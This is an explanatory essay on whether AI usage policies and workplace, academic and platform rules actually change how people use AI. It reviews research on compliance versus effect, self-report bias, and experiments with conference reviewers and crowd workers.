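# Do usage policies change how people use AI models?

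## Usage policies and what counts as an effect

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's written account of what people may and may not do with its models. Employers also write rules on which AI tools staff may use, for which tasks and with which data. Journals, conferences, schools and the online platforms where researchers recruit survey participants have their own rules on AI use. Together these documents cover many ordinary activities, from drafting a letter to reviewing a scientific paper. Counting the people who break a rule is fairly easy, but measuring the rule's effect also requires estimating how many would have done the same thing without it, which is much harder.

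### Who writes the rules, and for whom

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the company's Claude models and applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". This includes people who chat with Claude on the company's site, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers. Anthropic forbids some uses for everyone, including writing malware, designing weapons, running networks of fake accounts, having erotic chats, and handing in AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. It allows other uses under certain conditions. For example, an employer who screens job applicants with Claude must have a qualified person review each recommendation and must tell the applicants that AI played a part. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access".

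The other large developers follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force in their present form since November 20, prohibit real-money gambling, political campaigning and academic dishonesty as well as more obvious crimes, and warn that breaking the rules "may mean you lose access to our systems". OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid companies that buy its services from permitting their own end users to break the policies. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) consists of short commands ("Do not compromise the security of others' or Google's services") and names no penalty. The penalties appear on a help page with almost the same title, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which says that Google will notify users of a confirmed violation and may limit their AI products, or their whole Google account, for repeated ones.

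Meta's Llama 4 is a different case because it is an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. They accept Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. The agreement requires them to follow a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids them to "use, or allow others to use" the model for a list of purposes that includes passing off its output as human work. Meta may end the licence of anyone in breach, who must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". But Meta has no account to close, so if somebody breaks the policy on a private computer, either that person deletes the files voluntarily or Meta has to find out and go to court. Meta released a more recent open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list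 of forbidden uses. The model's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, still refers developers to a usage policy, but following that policy is not a condition of the licence.

Workplace AI rules tend to concern data and accounts more than purposes, so the same request can comply with a policy in one tool or account and break it in another. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Policy on the use of generative AI*, public servants may put confidential information into Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the province has under contract, if they log in with their government ID, but not into public tools such as ChatGPT. The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* requires state bodies to limit staff to approved accounts on approved equipment. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) lets state employees draft, summarise, brainstorm and write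 code with AI if they work in a browser or cloud environment on a state device and register with a state email address.

Such rules can also cover people who aren't employees, as the US Department of the Interior's (2026) do with contractors and affiliates. The threatened penalty is heavier than losing an account. Zywave's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy Sample* (2026), a template for employers to adapt, uses the standard wording "disciplinary action, up to and including termination". A template is evidence only of what employers may threaten, not of how often anyone loses a job.

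Journals, conferences, schools and survey platforms mostly set rules for people they do not employ but whose work they accept or reject, and they often penalize the work when someone breaks a rule. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) at every stage. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers who broke their assigned policy risked having their own submissions rejected. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to disclose any use of an LLM and may reject a paper without review if they do not.

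Survey platforms are more lenient. On Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, each study's instructions specify whether participants may consult outside sources. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, the platform warns participants it flags and can temporarily lock out those it flags repeatedly. MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, allows some scripts and automation but can suspend or close accounts under its *Acceptable Use Policy*.

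These rules overlap. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT, against the school's instructions, has also broken OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty. The school might notice, but OpenAI sees only a request for an essay, which is little evidence of cheating.

### The rule and the technical measures around it

Written rules usually come with technical measures. Developers filter outputs, monitor accounts and train models to refuse some requests. Employers block websites and log traffic. These measures work even on people who have never read a policy. For example, a model trained to refuse requests for phishing emails can block them whether or not a written policy also prohibits them.

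Usage policies and blocks also don't cover the same uses. Anthropic tells users that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and it lets them apply for adjusted safeguards for some security and life-science work. Many forbidden uses trigger no block, since a model asked to tidy up an essay has no way to determine whether the professor allows it. OpenAI describes its policies as "just one way we set clear expectations" within a larger safety system, which seems to be how developers generally see them.

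Organisations often introduce a written rule and a technical control together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 2023 the US General Services Administration issued an instruction on the responsible use of LLMs whose first provision was to block public AI tools from the agency's network. If use on that network then fell to nothing, the block would be enough to explain it, so the drop would be little evidence that the instruction's wording had an effect.

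In a hypothetical office of 100 workers, 60 would use a public chatbot if nothing prevented them. A network block alone reduces that number to 25, and adding a written rule reduces it to 20. The rule adds 5 points to a total fall of 40. Without the block, the rule might have had a larger effect, because there would have been more users to dissuade, or a smaller one, because people tend to take a rule more seriously when they can see it being enforced. The effect of a rule depends on its setting, so an estimate from one setting cannot simply be applied to another.

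### Effect and compliance rate

The effect of a policy is the difference between what people do under it and what they would have done without it. The compliance rate is the share of people, or of uses, that follow the policy. Organisations tend to report compliance, which readers can easily mistake for effect.

A policy's compliance rate does not measure its effect. If an employer bans an AI tool that only 8 of its 100 workers would have used, and all 8 keep using it, compliance is 92% but the ban has had no effect. If 80 of 100 workers at another firm would use the tool without a ban, and 50 use it under one, compliance is only 50% but the ban has cut use by 30 percentage points.

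| | Would use the tool without the rule | Use it under the rule | Compliance rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 8 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 92% | 0 points |
| Second employer | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 30 points |

Let *p*₀ be the share of people who would use the tool without the ban and *p*₁ the share who use it under the ban. Compliance is 1 − *p*₁ and the effect is *p*₀ − *p*₁. The compliance rate does not measure *p*₀, so it can only limit the range of possible effects. Since *p*₀ cannot be more than 1, the effect cannot exceed the compliance rate. A compliance rate of 92% is consistent with any effect from minus 8 to 92 percentage points, including zero. An effect of minus 8 would mean that the ban led 8 in 100 people to use the tool who otherwise would not have.

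Nobody observes *p*₀ directly. Comparing use before and after a rule is a poor way to estimate it for AI, because AI use has been growing quickly for other reasons. Suppose use would have risen from 40% to 60% over a year without the rule, but rose only to 50% with it. A before-and-after comparison would show a 10-point rise, even though the rule kept use 10 points lower than it would have been.

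*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that 506 ICML reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM had used one anyway, in 795 reviews. That is about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the total includes reviews written under the permissive Policy B, so 99% is not the compliance rate for Policy A. The organisers conceded that their method might catch only the most careless cases. Even a perfect count would give only *p*₁. Measuring the policy's effect would also require knowing how many of the same reviewers would have used an LLM had they promised nothing.

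Comparing Policy A reviewers with Policy B reviewers reveals little about the strict rule's effect, because nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so the strict group already leaned towards abstaining. ICML reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random to compare scores and outcomes. The same design could measure how the strict rule affects LLM use relative to the permissive one, since any difference between the randomly assigned groups beyond what chance would produce would have to come from the rule. The result would apply only to reviewers willing to work under either policy, who are perhaps the easiest to persuade.

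A measured effect can also be larger than the true effect. Suppose that of the 30 workers who gave up the tool at the second employer, 20 moved to a chatbot on their own phones. The firm's network logs would show an effect of 30 points when the true figure was 10. This is displacement, in which prohibited use moves to another account, tool or place instead of stopping.

Finally, all these numbers are counts of violations, and a violation is any use that breaks the applicable rule, whether or not it does harm. Misuse is a narrower category, covering prohibited use that harms others or is meant to, such as having a model write phishing emails. A reviewer under Policy A who asked a chatbot to smooth out a few sentences committed a violation, but Agarwal and colleagues explicitly did not judge the intentions of the people they caught or the quality of the reviews. In early 2021 OpenAI did not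 permit its customers to build tweet generators, so even a harmless one was a violation then, but its current policies contain no such ban.

Violations and misuse need not fall together. A rule could halve the number of violations by persuading well-meaning people to stop doing harmless things, without changing the amount of misuse. That may be good enough for a workplace rule about confidential data, since careless pasting can do damage, but it would be almost useless to a developer worried about weapons or fraud.

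### From the rule to the person

A written rule can change what somebody does only if, among other things, that person knows the rule exists, which can't be assumed. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026. Anthropic requires businesses to tell the public when they are talking to an AI, but not to name Claude or Anthropic, so a customer of such a business may be subject to Anthropic's policy without knowing that Anthropic is involved. ICML's reviewers were unusually well informed because each received notice of the one policy they had to follow.

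People can know about a rule without understanding it. Under Policy B, a reviewer could ask an LLM clarifying questions about a paper but could not ask it for a summary, and an honest reviewer could break that rule by accident. Google allows exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", but users have to guess how Google would weigh the two.

People also need a reason to obey. One reason is the penalty, including how likely it seems, how severe it is and how soon it would come. Another is that they accept the rule as right, or at least accept that whoever made it was entitled to. ICML tried to strengthen this second reason by surveying its community before it settled the rules and by letting reviewers state a preference. Either reason may be enough on its own, since people may obey a ban they think is silly because they fear for their jobs, or obey one they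 agree with without ever thinking about the penalty.

The last step is remembering the rule when using a model. An employee who understood and agreed with the training in January can still forget it in June and paste a client's letter into the wrong AI tool while rushing to meet a deadline.

A rule can lose people at several steps before it changes what they do, and these losses compound. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 80% of workers know a rule, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those have a reason to obey it, and 80% of those remember it in time. Only about 36% of workers make it through all four steps. If 80 of 100 workers would otherwise use the banned tool, and they are no different from the rest at each step, the rule stops about 29 of them, which is roughly the second employer's result. A sensible rule can therefore have a modest effect even if no one is especially defiant.

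The nearest large body of evidence on these steps comes from decades of research on why employees follow or ignore information security policies, which cover passwords, confidential files, personal devices and unapproved software. As with AI usage policies, an organisation forbids something convenient, the risk is remote, and most people who break the rule mean no harm. The comparison is close for workplace AI rules but looser for members of the public using a chatbot. An employee has a known identity, a manager, colleagues who may disapprove and a salary to lose, and the employer can insist on training. A chatbot user may have none of these ties to the developer, and may be able to replace a closed account with a new one or with a rival's product. However, the developer of a hosted model is better placed to monitor use, because prompts pass through its systems, while an employer may see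 nothing of what staff type into their own phones. The developer loses this advantage when people run a downloaded model.

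## What people say they will do and what they do

Most research on security policies measures compliance by asking employees about it. In a typical study, a few hundred workers fill in one questionnaire, rating statements such as "I intend to follow the information security policies and practices at work". They also rate how likely the company is to catch violators, how harsh the penalty would be and what their colleagues would think. The researchers then calculate which of these beliefs go with a stronger intention to comply, but they seldom find out whether the workers later complied.

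The other common method is the scenario. Respondents read a short story about an employee who, for example, emails customer records home to finish a report although the company forbids it, and rate how likely they would be to do the same. Being asked about someone else's conduct feels less like being asked to confess. Everyone also answers about the same act, whereas if asked about "the policy", one person may think of passwords and another of private browsing. Researchers can also vary the story at random. If a randomly chosen half of the respondents read that the company logs its email, and they rate themselves less likely to copy the employee than the other half do, then reading about the logging caused the difference in ratings. This does not show that logging would change what they actually do.

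The two methods may not measure the same thing. Marshall, Shadbad and colleagues (2022) noted that the field lacked statistical evidence that the two agree. Respondents may also misread the questions. In *What goes around comes around*, Gerdin, Kolkowska and Grönlund (2024) found that people did not always interpret questionnaire items on compliance as researchers intended.

### How much of the research rests on self-reports

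Jiang and colleagues tabulated 53 studies of employee rule-breaking published between 2000 and 2022, in the *Online Appendix* to a field study of deterrence (refraining from an act because one expects punishment). Of these studies, 49 rely only on self-reports. They classify 35 of the 49 as one-off surveys, 13 as studies using scenarios or systematically varied stories, and one as a study that questioned the same people repeatedly during their work.

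Only two of the 53 studies use records of behaviour, and neither isolates the effect of a written rule. Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared parts of an internet filter, which is a technical measure. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) studied what happened after an employer punished violators, but had no control group. Theirs is the only study in the table that looked at whether an effect lasted. One of the remaining two studies combined field observation with interviews and a survey, and the other is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies.

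Of the studies in the table, a scenario experiment by Trinkle and colleagues (2014) perhaps comes closest to testing a written rule. Participants rated themselves less likely to play social-network games on a company computer when the company had a policy on social networking. The experiment measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

### Intentions and acts

People's intentions partly predict their behaviour. *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Sheeran, covering 82,107 people, in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour on average. That is a respectable figure for psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

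The link between intention and behavior can be much weaker in security. In *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues (2020) surveyed hospital staff about six weeks after a security company had sent them a fake phishing email. Employees who had clicked on the link and those who had not received different web addresses for the survey, so the researchers could match answers to clicks without knowing names. Among 397 employees, stated intention to comply was not significantly related to clicking. The researchers' model, built on attitudes, social pressure, trust and similar factors, explained about 40% of the variation in intention but only 4% of the variation in clicking. Employees who felt busier and more pressured were more likely to click.

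This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The average answer on intention was 6.69 out of 7, and when nearly everyone gives the top answer, the answers can't be used to tell who will comply. The question also concerned security policies in general, not phishing, and the analysis included only about one in eight of the staff approached. Clicking on a phishing link is also often a mistake, whereas pasting a client's contract into a chatbot is deliberate, even if the person has forgotten the rule against it. Intentions may therefore predict that kind of violation better.

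An experiment by Jenkins and colleagues comes closer to the chatbot case. They hired 156 students, for course credit, as remote consultants to recommend a printer to a client. A policy forbade the students to reveal the client's name or contact details to third parties. All the students read the policy, stated how firmly they intended to follow it and passed a quiz on it. They then visited two vendors' websites, where a bot posing as a sales representative asked who the printer was for. Of the 79 students who saw a reminder of the policy just before each visit, 71 kept the client's details private. Only about half of the 77 who saw no reminder did so. In that group, how firmly students had intended to follow the policy had almost no relation to whether they revealed the details.

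These students had no obvious motive for breaking the rule. Jenkins and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of keeping a policy in mind while doing something else. In another of their experiments, students who needed one password averaged 3.4 out of 5 for following the password policy, while those who needed three averaged 1.7. People filling in a questionnaire don't have to make this effort, and they may not foresee how much they will need.

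### What people leave out

Some respondents also conceal what they do. Ling, Kale and Imas report in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026) that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers', on the theory that people are franker about others, and found a significant gap between the answers. The gap is not an exact measure of concealment, because students may overestimate what their peers do. But Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work.

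A list experiment avoids this problem more neatly. Researchers give one group a list of harmless activities and a second group the same list with one sensitive item added, such as cheating with AI. Respondents say only how many of the activities they have done, not which. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, then about 30% of people have done the sensitive activity, yet no individual has admitted to it. The newsletter The Cheat Sheet described a list experiment among undergraduates that found almost three times as many students cheating with AI as a direct question did.

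Under-reporting makes the effect of a rule especially hard to measure, because the rule itself can change how much people admit. Suppose that 50 of 100 employees use a chatbot and all 50 say so in a survey. After a ban, all 50 keep using it, but 30 of them conceal this in a second survey. Reported use would fall by 30 percentage points even though actual use had not changed. If people instead concealed their use at the same rate with and without the rule, a real fall would look smaller than it was.

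### Causes and outcomes from one questionnaire

Another difficulty with the usual design is that it measures the supposed cause and the supposed outcome by asking the same person at the same sitting. A respondent who wants to seem conscientious may agree both that the company would catch violators and that they intend to comply. The two answers are then correlated even if neither the belief nor the intention influences the other.

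Even a modest distortion can matter. If a general wish to look good accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two answers, and the other influences on them are unrelated, the answers will correlate at 0.3, which researchers in this field would report as a medium-sized finding. We also can't tell the direction of influence from a correlation. Employees who already follow the rules may pay more attention to reminders about monitoring, and so rate detection as more likely.

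These problems affect any summary of the field. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017) pooled 25 studies of compliance with security policies, sorted 105 of the studies' variables into 17 categories, and calculated each category's average correlation with compliance. They called correlations up to 0.30 small, 0.30 to 0.50 medium, and 0.50 to 0.67 large. The table gives the highest-ranked categories and those about detection, penalties and rewards.

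| Category | What respondents rated | Correlation with compliance | Rank of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Whether complying is a good thing | 0.57 | 1 |
| Personal norms and ethics | Whether the behaviour is right | 0.54 | 2 |
| Normative beliefs | Whether people who matter to them want them to comply | 0.54 | 3 |
| Top management commitment | Whether the organisation's leaders care about security | 0.47 | 4 |
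| Detection certainty | How likely management is to notice a violation | 0.41 | 6 |
| Punishment expectancy | How likely punishment is | 0.33 | 14 |
| Punishment severity | How harsh it would be | 0.11 | 16 |
| Rewards | Whether compliance brings rewards | 0.05 | 17 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so measures with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 share between 9% and 25% of their variation. Suppose half of a firm's staff say they will comply, and the staff are split into two equal groups by how likely they think detection is. With a correlation of 0.4, about 70% of the group who think detection more likely would say they will comply, compared with 30% of the other group. That difference is substantial, but it is between people who hold different beliefs under the same policy, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a policy rather than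 none.

The top of the ranking is somewhat suspect too. Thinking that compliance is good is nearly the same as intending to comply, so we would expect the two answers to correlate. Small changes in the question can also change the results. Rewards had a correlation of 0.19 with reported present compliance but −0.27 with intended compliance. Only five of the 25 studies asked about present compliance, and even those relied on employees' own reports.

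In 2019 the same three researchers published a larger version, covering 95 papers and 401 variables in 17 categories. It seems at first to contradict their 2017 version, which stressed the "relative weakness" of the link between compliance and rewards or punishment. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary in the *Online Appendix*, the 2019 version found medium effects (0.30 to 0.50) for both the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment.

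Most of the contradiction is only apparent. Detection certainty and punishment expectancy already had medium effects in 2017, though punishment expectancy ranked 14th of 17 because most of the other factors had stronger ones. The main change was in the effect of severity, which rose from 0.11 to at least 0.30. The earlier figure was an average of only six estimates, which varied more than chance would explain. Severity correlated at 0.29 with compliance with security policies in general, but at 0.04 with compliance with specific ones. The 2017 version also left out studies of computer misuse and other rule-breaking, while the 2019 version covered violations as well as compliance. People considering something plainly forbidden may well think more about the penalty than people deciding whether to update their antivirus software. This and the larger number of studies probably explain part of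 the increase.

The correlations mostly concern intentions. If the belief that one would be caught correlates at 0.41 with intention, intention correlates at 0.53 with behaviour (the square root of Sheeran's 28%), and the belief affects behaviour only through intention, then the belief correlates with behaviour at 0.41 × 0.53, or about 0.22. It would then account for about 5% of the differences in what people do, compared with 17% of the differences in what they say they will do.

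### Students under a hypothetical ban

The best-known figures on how people respond to AI bans have the same limits. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) analysed 634 responses to a survey of students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. The survey asked how likely students would be to use AI under various policies. With unrestricted use, 52.5% said they would be likely or extremely likely to use it. Under a ban, that share fell by 39.1 points to 13.4%, and 72.9% said they would be unlikely or extremely unlikely to use it.

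The size of the fall depends on what the ban is compared with. Contractor and Reyes compare it with explicit permission, but a college considering a ban may have no explicit policy. Under no explicit policy, 42.2% of the students expected to use AI, so the fall would be 28.8 points.

The students' answers about their current use suggest that these percentages can't be read as shares of users. In the same survey, 82.5% said they used AI for academic purposes, at a college that leaves the rules to departments and individual teachers. Yet barely half said they would be likely to use it even if there were no restrictions. Some presumably took "likely" to mean regular use, since almost a quarter of all the students used AI only a few times a semester. Such a student could truthfully say they were unlikely to use AI under a ban and still use it once or twice that semester.

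It is also easier to say you would follow a hypothetical ban than to follow a real one. Students read the rule in the question itself, so they can't have missed, misunderstood or forgotten it, whereas 19.2% of them found the AI rules in their actual classes unclear. Students in the survey described turning to AI when they faced deadlines and heavy workloads, but a hypothetical ban comes with no essay to finish. Some also complained that bans put honest students at a disadvantage to those who cheat in secret, which is hardly a concern when filling in a form.

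Contractor and Reyes acknowledge another weakness. Each student rated all the policies one after another, and someone who has just answered for unrestricted use may exaggerate the contrast when asked about the ban. The two economists draw reassurance from an earlier survey at the Norwegian School of Economics, reported in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024). Each student in that survey saw only one policy, assigned at random, and Contractor and Reyes report that the ban lowered AI use by about 28.9 points.

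The Norwegian design deals with the problem of question order, and random assignment means that the ban caused the difference in answers. But students were answering about an imagined course. The agreement between the two surveys is good evidence that students in different countries say they would cut back a lot under a ban, but much weaker evidence that they would do it. Both figures are more likely to overstate the effect of a real ban than to understate it, because respondents have reason to play down forbidden use and the question reminds them of the ban.

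### What records miss

Records of behaviour can't simply replace surveys, because they contain only detected violations. Network logs miss AI use on private phones, and ICML's count may miss rule-breaking by more careful reviewers. An anonymous survey can pick up some of what these records miss. People seldom have a reason to confess to violations they wouldn't commit, so the 13.4% of Middlebury students who expected to use AI despite a ban are fairly good evidence that a ban would not stop everyone.

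Comparisons between groups may also be informative even when biased answers make the totals unreliable. Male students at Middlebury were considerably more likely than female students to say they would use AI under a ban. Contractor and Reyes argue that such a difference is still informative if both groups distort their answers to the same degree. But that condition fails if women are more embarrassed than men to admit to breaking a rule.

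Researchers can sometimes check self-reports against other data. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with published analyses of student conversations with Claude and ChatGPT and found broadly the same pattern. Students often asked for explanations, and science students were especially heavy users. This supports what the students said about the tasks they use AI for, but it doesn't confirm what they said about bans, because researchers can rarely tell from a conversation log whether the student's teacher had allowed the request.

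Records also don't show people's motives. The hospitals knew who had clicked on the phishing link, but they could not have told from the clicks alone whether a nurse was rushing or thought the security rules were nonsense. The right remedy depends on the motive, since a reminder might help a nurse who was rushing but would only annoy one who dismissed the rules. To find out whether employees thought a rule was fair, or how they justified breaking it to themselves, researchers generally have to ask them.

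## Rules that are stated but not enforced

Most people who come across a rule on AI, whether in a course outline, at the start of a survey or while submitting a paper, see little sign of anyone checking. ICML is unusual because it looked for reviewers who broke its ban. Without visible checks, a rule can work only on people who know what it covers and are willing to follow it. In several studies of such rules, researchers estimated AI use from people's text or keystrokes, so the results depend less on self-reports.

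### Whether people read the rule

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters chose a quick way to join that skipped the privacy policy. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, but spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly everyone missed a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 93% agreed to the terms.

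A usage policy can be even harder to reach, because it may be a separate document that the terms only refer to, as with Meta's Llama 4. Probably few chatbot users have read one. They may still be able to guess much of what it contains, such as OpenAI's ban on creating malware. But a volunteer for a local candidate may not know that OpenAI also forbids political campaigning. Not having read the policy therefore matters most for uses that look harmless, and hardly at all for somebody planning a fraud.

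A rule can be an instruction of one or two sentences above a task rather than part of a long document. It then takes seconds to read, and people see it when the task is in front of them.

### Whether readers can tell what it covers

People who do read the rules may still not find an answer. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) applied the public AI rules and guidance of 20 Australian universities, collected in July 2026, to 15 imagined cases of student AI use, such as a student who has AI draft an outline and says so, or one who submits references that the AI made up. Poudyal used an AI agent to help gather and sort the evidence, then classified each of the 300 combinations of case and university.

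| What the university's documents implied | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly permitted | 0 | 0.0% |
| Permitted with conditions | 27 | 9.0% |
| Possible breach, but unclear | 97 | 32.3% |
| Clearly prohibited | 120 | 40.0% |
| No supportable answer | 56 | 18.7% |

The zero in the top row is less striking than it looks, because Poudyal counted a use as clearly permitted only if it needed no approval, disclosure or other condition. The amount of uncertainty is more informative. Possible breaches and combinations without an answer make up 153 of the 300, so in about half of them a student who had read every relevant document would still not be sure whether the use was allowed. But these shares depend on the choice of cases. A list with more outlines and fewer AI-written drafts would have produced more uncertainty and fewer prohibitions, so the 40% does not measure how much of students'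 actual AI use breaks the rules.

Comparisons between the cases don't have this problem. When a student disclosed an AI-generated outline and the assignment did not mention AI, the documents of 11 of the 20 universities gave no answer, and only one university's clearly prohibited it. When the assignment itself banned AI, the same outline was clearly prohibited at all 20. The least clear case was using AI to find sources that the student then checked, for which 16 universities' documents gave no answer.

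A default rule can tell students whether they may use AI when their teacher hasn't mentioned it. Curtin University's guidance requires written permission for AI use, so students without it know that they may not use AI. Only one of the 15 cases had no answer under that guidance. RMIT University refers students to their course requirements but has no fallback for courses that have none, and 10 of the 15 cases had no answer.

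Poudyal also had a second person classify 75 of the combinations without seeing the original labels, and the two agreed on 43 of them (57.3%). The individual labels are therefore unreliable, and the 18.7% may be too high, because the second reader more often found a conditional permission where Poudyal had found no answer. The disagreement also suggests that the rules are unclear. Both readers had a codebook and were trying to classify the cases correctly, and a student in a hurry is unlikely to do better.

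Poudyal studied documents and did not observe students, so the effect of unclear rules on behaviour is an open question. Such rules could lead cautious students to give up uses that the university would have allowed, and more confident students to assume that anything the rules don't mention is permitted.

For *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues gathered 694 documents from 101 US universities, picked out nine recurring rules and interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about what they do with them. Every university had at least one document that left AI use to the instructor's approval. But one student said they preferred not to ask for permission because they might learn that AI was off limits while everyone else went on using it.

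Mehreen and colleagues argue that wording affects what students do. Some of the documents call passing off AI content as one's own academic dishonesty, while others hold students accountable for any errors in AI output they hand in. Both kinds allow some use of AI. The students associated the dishonesty wording with hiding their use ("I pretend not to use it," one said) and the accountability wording with checking the AI's output. One student recalled a teacher who encouraged AI use and asked only for proper citations, which made acknowledging it feel routine.

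This is plausible, but interviews can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the teacher. An instructor who writes about dishonesty may also be stricter in class and grade disclosed AI use more harshly, which would give students reason to hide it however the rule was phrased. To test the wording, a university could randomly assign the two versions to sections of the same large course and compare how many students disclose AI use and how much AI text they hand in.

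The interviews are more informative about how students see enforcement. One student described a course that banned AI and concluded that "there's no consequences, I guess". Another said students would not follow a complete ban, having watched classmates get away with using AI and earn better grades. A third had used AI in a course that forbade it but avoided copying its text, and felt the work was "still all my own". Several teachers confirmed that they could not reliably check for AI use. We can't tell how common these attitudes are, because the researchers interviewed only 20 students and chose them partly for their varied AI use. But the interviews suggest that an unenforced rule may weaken over a semester as students see others break it, which a one-off experiment would miss.

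### Asking people not to use AI

The most informative experiment on asking people not to use AI dates from July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid people on Prolific to summarise the abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words, a tedious task that an LLM can do easily. In a preliminary study, they gave 168 workers no instructions about AI and estimated that about a third used it.

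They then randomly divided 720 other workers among nine versions of the task. A third of the versions didn't mention AI. In another third, the researchers asked workers to summarise the abstract "in your own words", which they called an indirect request. In the rest, they directly asked workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. Within each third, one version had no obstacle, one showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text, and one disabled copying and pasting.

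To estimate LLM use, the researchers generated summaries with OpenAI's models and trained a classifier on these and on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. After the task, they also asked the workers whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect their pay or accounts. Each cell in the table shows the classifier's estimate, followed by the share of workers who admitted using AI.

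| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% / 15.8% | 21.5% / 10.4% | 24.1% / 4.9% |
| Indirect | 28.5% / 13.2% | 19.8% / 6.6% | 19.3% / 3.6% |
| Direct | 24.0% / 3.0% | 15.9% / 6.6% | 15.8% / 9.1% |

On its own, the direct request lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 24.0%, but with about 80 people per version, a difference that small could easily be chance. Using all nine versions gives a better estimate. Use averaged 24.4% across the three versions with no request and 18.6% across the three with a direct request, a drop of about 6 percentage points, or roughly a quarter. Veselovsky and colleagues found that this effect was statistically significant. The indirect request lowered use by only about 2 points, which was not significant. The two obstacles each lowered use by 7 or 8 points. A direct request and an obstacle together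 brought use down to about 16%, which is still more than half of the original 27.6%.

The direct request also ended with a warning that "we will be monitoring to see if you use those tools", and some workers may have complied because they feared losing their pay. The 6 points are the combined effect of the request and the warning, which the experiment can't separate. The indirect request had no such warning, but it also left workers free to think that a lightly edited summary was in their own words.

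If the classifier wrongly flagged some human-written summaries in every group, all the estimates would be too high, but the differences between groups would be about right. It would be more worrying if workers who had read the request disguised the AI's text more carefully. The classifier would then miss more AI-written summaries in that group, and the request would seem more effective than it was.

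Workers' survey answers suggest that the direct request cut AI use by about four-fifths, while the classifier's estimates suggest a cut of about an eighth. Without a request or an obstacle, 15.8% of workers said that they had used AI, more than half of the classifier's estimate. With the direct request, only 3.0% said so, about an eighth of the estimate. As with surveys taken after a ban, the obvious explanation is that the request gave workers something to hide, and a promise that nobody would be punished was not enough to make them admit it.

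That explanation is probably right, but those two figures overstate the effect. They rest on about a dozen admissions in one group and about three in the other. Where copying and pasting was disabled, admissions rose from 4.9% without a request to 9.1% with a direct one. Averaged over the three columns, admitted use fell by about 40% and estimated use by about 24%, so the request seems to have reduced honesty as well as use.

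Stricter checks confirm that many workers who used AI did not admit it. The researchers identified 31 workers who had finished faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, or whose pasted text contained formatting from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted using AI. Both these checks and the classifier missed some users, since another 31 workers admitted using AI although neither method had flagged them.

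Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those written under the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. The workers who complied may therefore have written worse summaries than they would have with a model's help. That is a reasonable tradeoff in a study of how people write, but perhaps not for someone who just wants good summaries.

### Two platforms, two years later

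In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested a request not to use AI in an ordinary five-minute survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They detected AI use mainly through copying and pasting. For example, they flagged participants who copied a survey question and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open-ended answer. One version of the survey opened with a page that explained that the researchers wanted "real opinions of real people" and asked participants to agree not to use AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants were flagged in the version without this page, and none in the version with it.

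Each version had only 50 participants, so the fall was from four people to none. Xu and Malkin report a p-value of 0.970, meaning that chance could easily explain the fall. The p-value is that high because they adjusted it for the many other comparisons in their paper, so it isn't strong evidence that the request did nothing. Without the adjustment, it is about 0.12. With groups of this size, even if the request had stopped everyone from using AI, the p-value would have been below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at least six people in the plain version had used it.

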